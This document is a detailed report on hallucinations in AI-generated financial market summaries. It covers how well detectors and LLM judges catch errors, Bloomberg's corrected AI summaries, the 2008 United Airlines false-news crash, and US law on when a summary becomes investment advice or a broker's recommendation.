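If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious, they would find 45% of its errors. They would find 37% if they ranked answers by the model's own verdict on whether each was true, and 20% if they chose at random. The probe improves on both methods, but reviewers would still miss more than half the errors. The probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a firm usually lacks when it rents a model from another company. All three models in the study were small, and all the questions had numerical answers.

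### A second model as judge

Language models used as judges, as in Robinhood's own tests, have improved. In a 2024 study, they trailed detectors trained on labeled examples, but in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* they no longer do.

A language model used to judge summaries is most useful when it can compare the summary with its source. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) tested whether models could spot altered financial text and found that they did much better when they also had the original. Without it, their verdicts were unstable and often invalid. However, a model that has only the source can check whether the summary matches it, but not whether the summary is true.

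Language models used as judges make mistakes even when the correct answer is known. Wang had GPT-5.4-mini regrade 120 answers that a program had already graded against the correct figures. The judge agreed with the program on 90.0% of the answers marked correct and 93.3% of those marked wrong. Most of the disagreements concerned ambiguous conventions, which the judge graded inconsistently from one run to the next. The answers were single numbers, which should be easier to grade than a paragraph of explanation.

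The BNY researchers had GPT-4.1 assess every summary twice and counted a summary as hallucinated if either assessment found a hallucination. This reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, and two runs of the same model are likely to miss some of the same errors. The detector scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1, and people would need to check a sample to establish how often GPT-4.1 was right.

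*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that repeatedly revising long answers to financial questions helped only when the model received outside feedback, so asking a model to revise its own work is not a reliable substitute for checking it.

### Errors at scale

Suppose a broker publishes 100,000 different summaries a day, each making six claims, and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six claims in a summary are right is 0.99⁶, or about 94.15%, so about 5,850 summaries a day would contain at least one error.

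Now add a detector that catches 80% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 4,682 | 1,170 | 5,852 |
| Sound | 4,707 | 89,441 | 94,148 |
| Total | 9,389 | 90,611 | 100,000 |

If the broker withholds every summary the detector flags, the share of published summaries containing an error falls from 5.9% to about 1.3%, but about 1,170 faulty summaries still reach readers every day. Half the flagged summaries contain no error, because sound summaries are much more common than faulty ones. Reviewing each flagged summary for one minute would take about 156 hours a day, the work of 20 people on eight-hour shifts, so a broker would more likely replace flagged summaries automatically with a plain list of figures.

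All these rates are assumptions, and the result also depends on the type of error. With the miss rates that Chen and colleagues measured, about 400 faulty summaries would go undetected if every error were a wrong number, and about 2,200 if every error were a reasoning error. Errors may also cluster, for example when a model misreads one passage and bases three claims on it. The same number of false claims would then affect fewer summaries.

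In the example, the detector flags 9.4% of summaries but only 5.9% contain an error, so a firm should not report the flagged share as its error rate. If people have checked enough summaries to establish the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate, the firm can correct the figure by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (9.39% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 5.85%.

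### Why question-answering scores do not transfer

A detector's F1 score depends on how common hallucinations are in the test. If half the summaries were faulty, the detector in the example would score 0.86, close to the best scores on PHANTOM. On the broker's 100,000 summaries, where fewer than 6% are faulty, it would score 0.61. Its catch rate and false-alarm rate would be the same, but a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

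The tasks also differ, because a question specifies which fact to find, while a model writing a summary must decide what matters. It can mislead by leaving something out, such as the unchanged forecast, even if every sentence is correct. Summaries also contain several claims, so a low error rate per question can mean a much higher chance of an error somewhere in a summary. Alansari and Luqman write that summaries written in new words are more prone to hallucination than those assembled from sentences in the source.

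Benchmarks use fixed documents, often old ones. FinQA's filings date from 1999 to 2019, so a newer model may have seen them in training. A live summary may depend on news that is minutes old, incomplete or contradicted by another report, and the software may give the model the wrong passage. In a conversation, the model may also lose track of which company or year the user means. *K-FinHallu* found that earlier financial benchmarks did not adequately cover such errors.

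When Wang trained the probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, another set of questions about company reports, or did the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, even though the two sets are similar. Market summaries differ much more from either set than the sets differ from each other. When a summary explains a price move, there is usually no correct answer to score it against.

Live products could also do better than these scores suggest. A short news story is easier to summarize than a 100-page filing, and a well-designed product does calculations with ordinary code. The benchmarks show likely weaknesses but don't measure the error rate of a particular service.

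A deployer has to test its own summaries, as FINRA expects of brokers. Published corrections such as Bloomberg's can't replace this testing because they include only the errors that someone noticed. To test figures, *FAITH* (2025) describes an automated method that hides a number in an annual report and has the model recover it, so the report itself supplies the correct answer. A firm could repeat this with each new batch of filings at little cost. When staff check a sample of summaries against the sources, they should include some that the hallucination detector passed.

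## Errors that reached investors at Bloomberg and United Airlines

Bloomberg, the financial news and data company, launched AI summaries of its articles on January 15, 2025. Each summary has three bullet points and accompanies a new story by a Bloomberg journalist, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg debuts GenAI news summaries*. The summaries appear on the Bloomberg terminal, a subscription service for financial professionals, and on the company's website, where retail traders can also read them.

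The model only has to condense one finished article, but it still made mistakes that Bloomberg had to correct publicly. One summary of a story about the sale of steel mills wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans (The Washington Times, 2025). Union opposition can delay or stop a sale, so the error could have changed an investor's view of the deal. In a single week, Bloomberg also took down two summaries of stories about President Trump's tariffs. One gave the date when tariffs would start without attributing it, which could have made someone's claim look like an established fact. Bloomberg said only that the other contained an "inaccuracy".

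Bloomberg said its subject experts evaluate summaries to improve the model. This helps later summaries more than the one a reader has just opened. A spokesperson also said that journalists have "full control over whether a summary appears", before and after publication. *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff disputed this, saying they could not stop the tool from publishing errors. Both accounts can be true if journalists are allowed to remove a summary but often see it only once it is live.

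Readers may also miss an error, even when the correct article is just below the summary. In a lecture covered in *‘Paywalls safest way to guarantee journalistic jobs’ says Bloomberg editor in chief* (Maher, 2024), the editor, John Micklethwait, said customers liked the summaries, some of which were evidently in use before the official launch. His journalists worried that people would read the summary instead of the story, and he agreed that some might.

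### What the corrections imply about the error rate

The Washington Times found at least 20 removed summaries through a Google search. Darcy cites a higher count by the New York Times, which found errors on at least three dozen article pages. Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards.

Calculating a rate from the higher count requires the number of summaries Bloomberg published. Micklethwait put Bloomberg's output at about 5,000 stories a day, which is the upper limit for daily summaries. The true number is probably lower, because only stories by Bloomberg's journalists get a summary. The table covers the 73 days from the launch to March 28, around when the New York Times published its count.

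| Summaries a day (assumed) | Total in 73 days | 36 errors as a share | 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,650 | 0.99% | 37 |
| 500 | 36,500 | 0.10% | 365 |
| 2,500 | 182,500 | 0.02% | 1,825 |
| 5,000 | 365,000 | 0.01% | 3,650 |

The public count matches Bloomberg's own figure only if the company published about 50 summaries a day, which is implausibly few because Darcy writes that the feature appeared at the top of most stories. If Bloomberg published 2,500 summaries a day, about 1,825 would have fallen short of its standards, and the newspaper would have found about one in 50 of them.

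Not all of those 1,825 summaries would have misled a reader. A summary can fail an editorial standard because it is clumsy or omits the main point, and journalists may have removed some before publication. The reply, as The Washington Times reports it, does not explain what the standards were or who judged the summaries. Still, a 1% failure rate would be fairly good. If each summary had three bullet points that failed independently, about one bullet in 300 would be faulty.

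Published corrections undercount errors. A correction appears only if somebody notices the mistake, tells Bloomberg and persuades an editor to act, and the editor then leaves a notice instead of quietly deleting the text. A Google search finds the notice only if Google has indexed the page, so it would miss anything that appeared solely on the terminal. Whether an error gets corrected also depends on its type. The steelworkers know their own position and can complain when a summary gets it wrong, but nobody is in a similar position to object to an invented reason for a price move.

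A correction may also come too late for anyone who has already traded. Micklethwait estimated that prices now move about five seconds after Bloomberg publishes unexpected news, down from about ten earlier in his time there.

### How an old bankruptcy story became news

In September 2008, a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt cut its parent company's share price by three quarters within minutes. Ordinary software, and then a person, had mistaken a real six-year-old newspaper article for new, and no language model was involved.

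United's parent company, UAL Corporation, filed for bankruptcy protection on December 9, 2002, and emerged from it in early 2006. The Chicago Tribune reported the filing, and its owner, Tribune Company, kept the article in an online database shared by all its newspapers, including the Sun Sentinel in Florida.

Tribune Company's *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008) traces the article's return to a single visit at about 1:00 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday, September 7, 2008. The business section had few readers at that hour, so the company believes one visit was enough to put the article on an automatic list of most viewed stories.

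*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account of how its crawler, the software that scans websites for new pages, picked up the article that night. The crawler found no link to the article at 1:17 a.m., found one at 1:36 and followed it 19 seconds later. The article had no date of its own, but the page showed "September 7, 2008" above it, so Google News indexed it as a new story. The first reader clicked through from Google News three minutes later.

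Tribune Company and Google blamed each other. Tribune said Google's crawler had visited the same article at the same address on September 2 and 3 and had apparently treated it as old. It also said it had asked Google months earlier to stop crawling its newspapers' sites for Google News. Cohen wrote that Google News first crawled the story through the new link. Whoever was right about the earlier visits, the newspaper's page displayed a misleading date and Google's software relied on it.

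On Monday morning, an employee of Income Securities Advisors, a Florida investment newsletter, searched Google for "bankruptcy" and "2008". The newsletter's president told reporters that the United story was the top result, according to ABC7 New York. The story described a filing on Monday, coincidentally the same day of the week as the search. The employee posted a summary to the Bloomberg terminal, which carries material from outside firms alongside Bloomberg's own news.

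A careful reader could have spotted the mistake. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12. Reader comments below it were dated 2002, according to a Tribune statement quoted by Out-Law News. Tribune also complained in the statement that nobody who passed the story on seemed to have read it.

A person posted the summary, although the Los Angeles Times editorial *United it fell* argued that the episode would not have happened if a human being had been involved somewhere between the newspaper and Bloomberg. Human review would have helped only if the reviewer had checked the date.

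### What happened to the share price

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed the day from press reports and trading data. They put the newsletter's post at 10:53 a.m., ten minutes later than the time its president gave.

| Eastern time, September 8 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | Trading ends on Friday | $12.30 |
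| 10:53 a.m. | The newsletter's summary reaches the terminal | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The steep fall begins | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A Bloomberg News headline cites the old article | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq, the exchange, halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg publishes United's denial | Trading halted |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg publishes a correction | Trading halted |
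| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | Trading ends | $10.92 |

The price hit bottom before Bloomberg's own headline appeared, so the newsletter's post probably set off the selling. The shares had recovered more than half of their loss before Bloomberg published the denial. Some traders must have doubted the story or thought the shares were too cheap at $3 even if it was true.

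More than 15 million shares changed hands within minutes, according to PBS NewsHour's *United Airlines Tallies Damage From False Stock Report*. Nasdaq let the trades from the worst 13 minutes stand and allowed no appeal. A shareholder who sold 1,000 shares at the low received $3,000 for stock worth $10,920 by the close, and the buyer gained the difference. The shareholder could have sold without reading the story, through a stop order, which is a standing instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level.

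At the stock's lowest point, United had lost about $1.2 billion of its $1.6 billion market value. Four other large U.S. airlines fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest and closed 2.5% to 5.3% lower, although the false story was not about them. Investors may have thought that whatever had supposedly bankrupted United would hurt its competitors too.

### How long the effect lasted

A correction should in principle cancel a false report and return the price to where it would otherwise have been. To estimate that price, Carvalho and colleagues extended the idea of beta from one factor to three: the American stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. Their model is

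r_UA − r = c + β_M(r_M − r) + β_A(r_A − r) + β_O(r_O − r) + e

r_UA is the return on United's shares, r is the return on a risk-free investment, and r_M, r_A and r_O are the returns on three factors, which are the market, the airline index and oil. Each β is United's beta for one of these factors, c is a constant, and e is the part the factors do not explain. The researchers estimated the model from price changes over 15-minute intervals in the six months before the episode. They then applied it to the days that followed, using the actual movements of the three factors.

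For the rest of that week, United's shares traded on average 19% below the estimate. A trader who bought at $11.25 when trading resumed, expecting a quick recovery, would have been down 19% three days later, at the September 11 low of $9.12. The price did not reach the estimated level until September 16. From then until September 24, the average gap was 0.3%.

The model explained only about 40% of the ordinary variation in United's returns, and the case involved one company in a very unusual month. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, and United had financial ties to one of Lehman's main banks. In *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?*, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) therefore added a measure of the health of American banks to the model, but it barely changed the result. They also tested whether the shares had become harder to trade and whether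 investors had grown wary of all news about the company, but the data supported neither explanation. They left the cause of the slow recovery open.

Other research agrees that United recovered slowly but agrees less about its competitors. In *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014) estimated that airlines and United's suppliers together lost $4.2 billion in value, and found that the other companies rebounded after the retraction. Carvalho and colleagues found that the effect on the four other airlines lasted about as long as it did for United. They attribute the difference to Marshall and colleagues' use of broad industry indices, which can hide slow recoveries at individual companies.

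United may also be an exception among companies of its size. *Fake News in Financial Markets* (2017) found that the fake articles it examined temporarily affected the share prices of small companies but not large ones, probably because reliable information about small companies is harder to obtain. If the same holds for AI market summaries, errors about little-known shares and cryptocurrencies are the most likely to move prices.

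### A faithful summary of a stale source

The newsletter's summary appears to have been faithful to the article, but it was false as a statement about September 2008. A language model could make the same mistake if it received the article with the wrong date.

The risk grows when a product draws on several articles. Bloomberg later added a tool that summarizes the most relevant news about a company (WatersTechnology, *Bloomberg expands GenAI summary options on Terminal*). Such a tool has to establish which stories are current before the model writes anything. Comparing the 97-cent share price in the United article with a live quote would have exposed the problem, as would searching for a company announcement that day, and both checks are simple to automate.

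### Why losses from AI summaries are hard to observe

The Washington Times does not link any of Bloomberg's faulty summaries to a trade or a price move. A false social media post did move the whole market in April 2025. WBHM (2025) describes how a noncommittal answer by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, became a headline on X that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The episode shows again how quickly investors act on false text, but neither case establishes that anyone lost money because of an AI market summary.

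A loss caused by an AI error would leave much less evidence than the United episode did. In 2008 everyone saw the same story, two companies had logs accurate to the second, and the price fell by three quarters with no other news to explain it. An AI market summary may be on screen for only a few minutes before it is replaced, and a chatbot's answer may reach just one person. Trading records do not show what a customer had read. Real news often moves the price at the same time, and a customer who sold because of an invented forecast cut may never learn that it was false. Some customers would profit by luck and have no reason to complain.

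The trades an error causes can also be too small to affect the market. Suppose 10,000 customers of a broker open a summary with a false claim, and 2% of them sell within the hour instead of the usual 1.5%. The error has caused 50 extra sales. If each is worth $500, the total is $25,000, too little to notice in the normal trading of any large company's shares. If the price then rises 5%, those 50 customers together miss out on $1,250.

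Only the broker could detect this, because it knows which customers opened the summary and what they did next. If it expected 150 sales and saw 200, the difference would be well beyond ordinary chance variation. To make the comparison, it would have to keep every version of each summary, record who saw each version, and identify the false ones afterwards.

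## When a summary becomes advice or a recommendation

US law uses one test to decide whether an AI market summary makes its publisher an investment adviser and another to decide whether it counts as a broker's recommendation. The first depends mainly on whether the publisher deals with its readers as individuals, and the second mainly on whether the summary urges the customer to trade. The same summary can therefore create a duty for a broker but not for a publisher.

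### Advisers and publishers

The Investment Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them, "either directly or through publications or writings". It also covers anyone who, for compensation and as part of a regular business, issues analyses or reports about securities. This second part doesn't require advice, so a website that charged for AI market summaries would be an investment adviser unless one of the Act's exclusions applied.

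But the Act excludes the publishers of "bona fide" newspapers, news magazines and business or financial publications "of general and regular circulation". Congress did not define these terms, and the leading interpretation comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters, the main one of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers and mixed general market commentary with specific recommendations to buy, sell or hold. The SEC sued to stop him from publishing without registration. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part ruled for Lowe, three of them for a different reason from the majority.

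Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, took "bona fide" to mean genuine. A genuine publication contains disinterested commentary and analysis rather than promotional material from a "tout" who pushes a share. The term describes the publication, not its publisher, so Lowe's convictions did not count against his newsletters.

The word "impersonal" does not appear in the exclusion. Stevens drew that condition from the Act's history, which showed that Congress mainly wanted to regulate people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Lowe sent every subscriber the same text, so it was not personal advice even though it recommended particular shares.

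A publication has general and regular circulation if the publisher offers it to the public and does not time it to particular market events. Lowe had advertised two issues a month but published only eight in 15 months. The majority still considered the newsletter regular because nothing suggested that he had timed the issues to exploit market activity.

The majority read the exclusion broadly because registration works like a license, and licensing the press raises serious First Amendment problems. Justice White, writing for the other three justices, thought that Lowe was an investment adviser but that the Constitution did not allow the SEC to stop him from publishing altogether. Under White's reading, a paid summary service would generally be an adviser.

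The exclusion has limits that matter for AI products. Lowe also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. A lower court barred him from giving them information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not contest the ban on a hotline for personalized advice. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress did not mean to exclude publications that advisers distribute as a normal part of serving their clients, so an adviser that sends its clients AI market summaries cannot use the exclusion to avoid its duties for those summaries.

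### Seeking Alpha's ratings and alerts

Lowe wrote his newsletter without any information about his readers' portfolios, but many current services have that information. In *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered whether such a service still counts as a publication.

Seeking Alpha, an investment website, had more than 200,000 subscribers to its premium services. They could read articles by independent authors and see ratings for thousands of shares, with overall grades such as "Strong Buy". If they linked their brokerage accounts, Seeking Alpha alerted them when it changed the rating of a share they owned, and warned them if one was "at high risk of performing badly". They could also search for shares by their own criteria or compare possible investments.

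Two subscribers sued Seeking Alpha in July 2023 on behalf of a proposed class. They argued that the company was an unregistered investment adviser and that their subscription contracts were therefore void, and they asked for their money back. They sued under state law, but both sides agreed that the court should interpret that law in line with the federal Act. Judge Victor Marrero dismissed the case even though he assumed, as a judge must at that stage, that the subscribers' factual allegations were true.

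The subscribers first objected to the service's timing. *Lowe* contrasts publications on a regular schedule with bulletins that respond to "episodic market activity". Seeking Alpha posted news day and night and changed its ratings whenever conditions changed. Marrero replied that a publication is regular if readers can count on it to update when news breaks. A rule requiring fixed intervals would deny the exclusion to virtually all modern financial news organizations. He read the passage in *Lowe* as describing fraudsters who send out occasional tips, not as a ban on covering events.

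This helps publishers whose software writes a summary whenever a share price jumps. Some lawyers are more cautious. National Law Review's *Navigating the Publisher's Exclusion Under the Advisers Act* (2025) advises that anything published outside a regular schedule must not include commentary tied to market-sensitive events. Taken literally, that advice would be a problem for any newspaper that covers an unexpected merger, so Marrero's reading seems more sensible.

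The subscribers also argued that alerts about their own holdings were personal advice. Marrero disagreed because the alerts only filtered content that any other subscriber could find or sign up for. The subscribers had not alleged that Seeking Alpha wrote any article, rating or warning for them and delivered it only to them.

Marrero distinguished two cases in which publishers had gone further. In *SEC v. Park*, the SEC alleged that the owner of a website misled members about his own trades in shares he recommended, and timed his advice to profit from the price changes. In a 2006 case, the newsletter publisher Weiss Research sent trading instructions to subscribers' brokers, who carried them out automatically. The SEC found that this gave Weiss effective control over subscribers' trades and took the program outside the exclusion. A publisher that connected its summaries to a trading agent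 would face the same problem.

Katten, a law firm, reads *Lingley* as some reassurance for publishers with customizable features, but warns companies that offer automatic trading or model portfolios to remain careful. The decision has other limits. It comes from a single trial judge, whose rulings do not bind other courts, and he gave the subscribers 30 days to amend their complaint. They also had not alleged that anything Seeking Alpha published was false.

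### Who decides what an adviser is

The publisher's exclusion matters only if a firm meets the basic definition of an adviser. That definition includes the words "for compensation", which can be disputed. They were at issue in *U.S. Sec. & Exch. Comm’n v. Amah* (2026), in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

Evarist Amah had raised money from members of his religion for a trading program. In June 2018 he sent them a report showing a 5.96% gain for the year, although a month earlier he had approved a statement showing a 78% loss by the end of March. The appeals court upheld the finding that he had committed fraud under two other securities laws.

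The trial court held that he was also an investment adviser. It found that the SEC had not shown that these investors paid him or that he expected them to, but it accepted the SEC's view that he was an adviser because he expected payment from other clients. In 2024, however, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes themselves and may not defer to an agency merely because the wording is ambiguous. The appeals court therefore set aside the part of the judgment based on the Advisers Act and sent the question back to the trial court.

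*Amah* does not establish that the SEC was wrong. The order sets no precedent, and the trial court could independently reach the same interpretation as the SEC. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026) notes that courts may still give the agency's view some respect.

A similar dispute could arise over chatbots, which many people use for free while others pay for subscriptions. The SEC might argue that a company with paying users is also an adviser to its free users, or that hoping to sell them subscriptions is enough to make it one. After *Amah*, the SEC would have to defend that position from the text of the statute. In *Lowe*, the Supreme Court had already declined to defer to an SEC interpretation of the publisher's exclusion because the agency had drafted it 37 years after Congress passed the Act.

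### How regulators identify a recommendation

Brokers rely on a separate exclusion from the Advisers Act. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explains in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (2023) that the exclusion covers brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. If a Robinhood digest were advice, a customer could argue that part of the Gold membership fee is special compensation, and Robinhood could answer that the fee pays for the membership as a whole.

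A broker outside the Advisers Act still owes the best-interest duty when it makes a recommendation. The most useful examples are in *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which FINRA's predecessor issued when online brokerage was new. An important factor is whether a customer would reasonably see the communication as a "call to action". The more closely the broker tailors a communication to a particular customer or group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. The test is objective, so the broker's intent is not decisive.

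| Feature | Generally not a recommendation | Generally a recommendation, or likely to be one |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A library of reports that customers can look up, even if the reports say "buy" or "sell" | The same report with a message that the customer should act on it |
| Search tools | A tool that finds shares by broad, objective criteria the customer chooses | A tool that takes the customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and lists securities to buy or sell |
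| Alerts | News about the customer's holdings, within a scope the customer selects | A pop-up encouraging a particular customer to buy a share |
| Portfolio planning | A suggested mix such as 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% cash | The suggested mix followed by a list of securities that would achieve it |
| Customer data | Gathering information without suggesting anything | Software that studies a customer's activity and then sends specific trading suggestions |

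The examples are guidance, and different facts can change the answer. Several messages that are each harmless can together amount to a recommendation. A disclaimer can help explain the purpose of general information, but it cannot remove the broker's obligation if a customer would reasonably take the message as a recommendation. FINRA also tells brokers to review carefully any unrequested information about a security that they send to a particular customer, unless it is general or administrative. Brokers have had notice since 2001 that the same standards apply whether an employee or a computer program decides to send the information.

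The SEC adopted the same approach in its 2019 release on Regulation Best Interest. Some firms asked it to define "recommendation", but it refused because any definition could cover too much or too little. A further factor it listed, taken from earlier guidance, is whether the communication would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security. General education about topics such as diversification and inflation is not a recommendation, as long as it doesn't come with one.

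A broker that tells a customer to keep a share is also making a recommendation. If the broker has agreed to monitor the account, the SEC treats even silence after a scheduled review as an implied recommendation to hold. The agreement need not be in writing, and can arise from what the broker's conduct leads the customer to reasonably expect. A broker that reviews an account voluntarily has not agreed to monitor it. It could become unclear whether a broker has agreed to monitor an account if an AI assistant promised to "keep an eye on" someone's shares, or if regular portfolio digests led customers to expect a warning whenever they should sell. The SEC advises brokers that do not monitor accounts to disclose this clearly and keep their other communications consistent with it.

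### What follows from a recommendation

A recommendation triggers the four obligations of Regulation Best Interest. The broker must make disclosures. It must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. It must also have written policies to identify conflicts and to disclose or reduce them, and policies designed to ensure that it complies with the whole rule.

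The care obligation is the part of the rule most relevant to hallucination. Suppose a broker's model invents a forecast cut for the company that earned $412 million, and the broker recommends selling the shares because of it. The broker could hardly claim a reasonable basis if nobody had checked the forecast cut against the company's announcement. But not every mistake violates the rule. If the company itself had published a wrong figure and the broker had used reasonable care, a recommendation based on that figure might still comply.

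The recommendation must also fit the customer. Caspi and colleagues point out that language models are opaque, so it is hard to determine whether a model took the customer's information into account. A record of the information the model received would help, but it would not prove that the model used it properly.

Conflicts of interest matter because some brokers earn money from every trade. Trading firms pay them for sending customers' orders, an arrangement called payment for order flow. A broker paid this way earns revenue when a summary prompts a customer to sell, even if the summary is false. The SEC allows brokers with conflicts to make recommendations but prohibits them from putting their own interests ahead of the customer's.

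The best-interest duty applies to a particular recommendation when the broker makes it, not to trades that customers choose for themselves. According to National Law Review's *SEC Adopts New Broker Dealer Rule Also Affecting Investment Advisers*, the SEC expressly stated that it neither created nor intended a private right of action, so a customer who lost money on a false recommendation would need another legal basis to sue.

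### Massachusetts and Robinhood's app prompts

Massachusetts took a broader view of what an app can recommend. In 2020 it adopted a rule that brokers owe customers a fiduciary duty when they give investment advice or make recommendations. The rule is stricter than Regulation Best Interest because brokers must consider only the customer's interests when they make recommendations. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not by itself satisfy the rule.

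Later that year, the state's securities regulators brought a case against Robinhood, alleging that lists such as "100 Most Popular" and "Top Movers", and other features that encouraged customers to use the app, amounted to investment recommendations. Robinhood replied that it was a "self-directed" broker that gave no advice. It also sued to have the fiduciary rule struck down and won in a lower court. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reversed that decision in August 2023 and upheld the rule. The court did not decide whether these features were recommendations, because that depended on disputed facts.

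Robinhood settled with the Massachusetts Securities Division in January 2024. The Division's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* (2024) describes the prompts Robinhood sent to customers. Some customers who had just deposited money received a notification that read, "Can't decide which stocks to buy?" and directed them to the list of the 100 most popular. Another said that choosing stocks was hard and that they could start by checking which prices were changing most. About half of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors, and for part of the period the median account held about $240.

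These notifications didn't need to contain anything false to influence beginners, because even an accurate list of popular shares can steer beginners toward those shares. The notifications named no shares themselves, so they were less specific than an AI market summary. But they offered a way to choose to people who had money ready to invest, and that context would matter a good deal under the 2001 notice.

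The settlement left the question open. The order states that Robinhood lacked procedures reasonably designed to supervise its prompts, which Robinhood neither admitted nor denied. Its spokesperson told InvestmentNews that the order did not find that the features themselves broke the fiduciary rule (*Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*). *Robinhood Settles Massachusetts Regulators’ Trading Case for $7.5 Million* (Insurance Journal, 2024) reports that the company paid $7.5 million and agreed to overhaul its practices. The payment also settled a separate investigation into a data breach.

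Robinhood agreed to stop sending Massachusetts customers notifications that highlight specific lists, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood agrees to pay $7.5M fine to settle with Massachusetts securities regulator*. It also had to add disclosures to its lists and hire an independent consultant to evaluate the remaining features. The state obtained these changes without proving that any prompt was a recommendation. A regulator could likewise pursue a broker for poor supervision of AI market summaries without proving that the summaries are advice.

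### Four versions of the same summary

The false summary of the invented company reported a fall in revenue and a forecast cut that never happened. The table applies both tests to that summary and gives the likely result for four ways different firms might present it.

| How the reader gets the summary | From a publisher | From a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees it on the share's page | Not an adviser | Not a recommendation |
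| The reader gets it because she holds the share | Probably not an adviser | Probably not a recommendation if she asked for such alerts |
| "Consider trimming" follows it | Not an adviser if everyone gets the same text | Probably a recommendation |
| A chatbot gives it after she states her age and savings | The exclusion probably doesn't apply | A recommendation once the answer suggests buying, selling or holding |

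A summary **shown to everyone** is the easiest case. A publisher that shows it is doing what Lowe did, except that Lowe also recommended trades. For a broker, the summary resembles the news and research in an online library, which count as information under the 2001 notice. The broker has not made a recommendation, but the forecast cut is still false, so the broker may have broken the rules on misleading communications.

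A publisher can rely on *Lingley* if its model writes one summary about a share and software sends that same summary to every reader who holds the share. The reader's portfolio then determines only whether they receive the summary.

The argument is weaker if the model writes a separate text for each reader. A summary that begins "Your largest holding fell 6% today" may be written for only one person, and Marrero's reasoning depended on content that was available to any subscriber. The publisher could reply that filling in the size of a holding is arithmetic, and that anyone with the same portfolio would get much the same text. That reply is persuasive only until the model goes beyond facts about the portfolio and judges what the fall means for this reader, for example by telling her that she is taking too much risk.

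A broker can best defend a summary as news rather than a recommendation when it is an alert about a customer's holdings. If the customer asked for such alerts and chose their scope, that should usually decide the matter. The opposing argument is that a sudden message about a cut forecast, perhaps beside a sell button, would reasonably influence a shareholder to sell. Massachusetts also included notifications about price changes in customers' own shares among the features that Robinhood had failed to supervise properly. But bad news is not normally a suggestion to trade, and brokers could hardly send any if it were. A broker that sends these summaries without being asked is in a weaker position.

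The hallucination should not turn this alert from news into a recommendation. Regulators look at how a reasonable customer would understand a message, and a customer would read a false report of a forecast cut the same way as a true one. The error did make the alert more likely to cause a trade, because an accurate version would have reported higher revenue and an unchanged forecast, which gives a shareholder much less reason to sell.

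A summary may be followed by "consider trimming", which suggests selling part of a holding. A publisher that gives every reader this suggestion still has the publisher's exclusion, since Lowe's newsletters contained more direct advice than that.

The suggestion to "consider" the trade is better seen as a recommendation, especially if the broker sends it only to holders of the share. It refers to a specific trade in a specific share, and FINRA warns that urging a large group of customers to invest can trigger the same duty as urging one. A broker could argue that "consider" leaves the decision to the customer, that the text gives no amount and that everybody sees it. The 2001 notice also allows brokers to offer research reports that contain recommendations, but those reports have an identifiable author, and the notice refers to the author's recommendation. A broker cannot as easily attribute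 words added by its own model to someone else.

The broker would then need a reasonable basis for making the suggestion to each retail customer who received it. It would be hard to have one if the broker sent the same text to thousands of people without considering their finances.

A reader tells a broker's chat assistant that she is 67, has $80,000 in savings and owns shares in the company, then asks what happened today. If the assistant replies with only the summary, the broker can argue that it answered a factual question. But she explained her situation before asking and might reasonably take an alarming answer as advice about it, so this is a close case. The reply becomes a recommendation if the assistant adds that someone her age should own less of the stock, or that she should keep her shares. It would then closely resemble the 2001 example of a tool that asks for a customer's age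 and finances before suggesting trades.

A publisher that offered the same chat would have trouble relying on the exclusion, because a private exchange about one reader's savings looks much more like Lowe's hotline than his newsletter. Its best argument would be that the Supreme Court had in mind relationships of trust between people, in which an adviser might control the client's money, whereas a chatbot doesn't control anyone's money and the same software answers everyone. But the Court described advisers as providing personalized advice in writing or in speech, and the chatbot's reply fits that description of advice if it takes the reader's age and savings into account.

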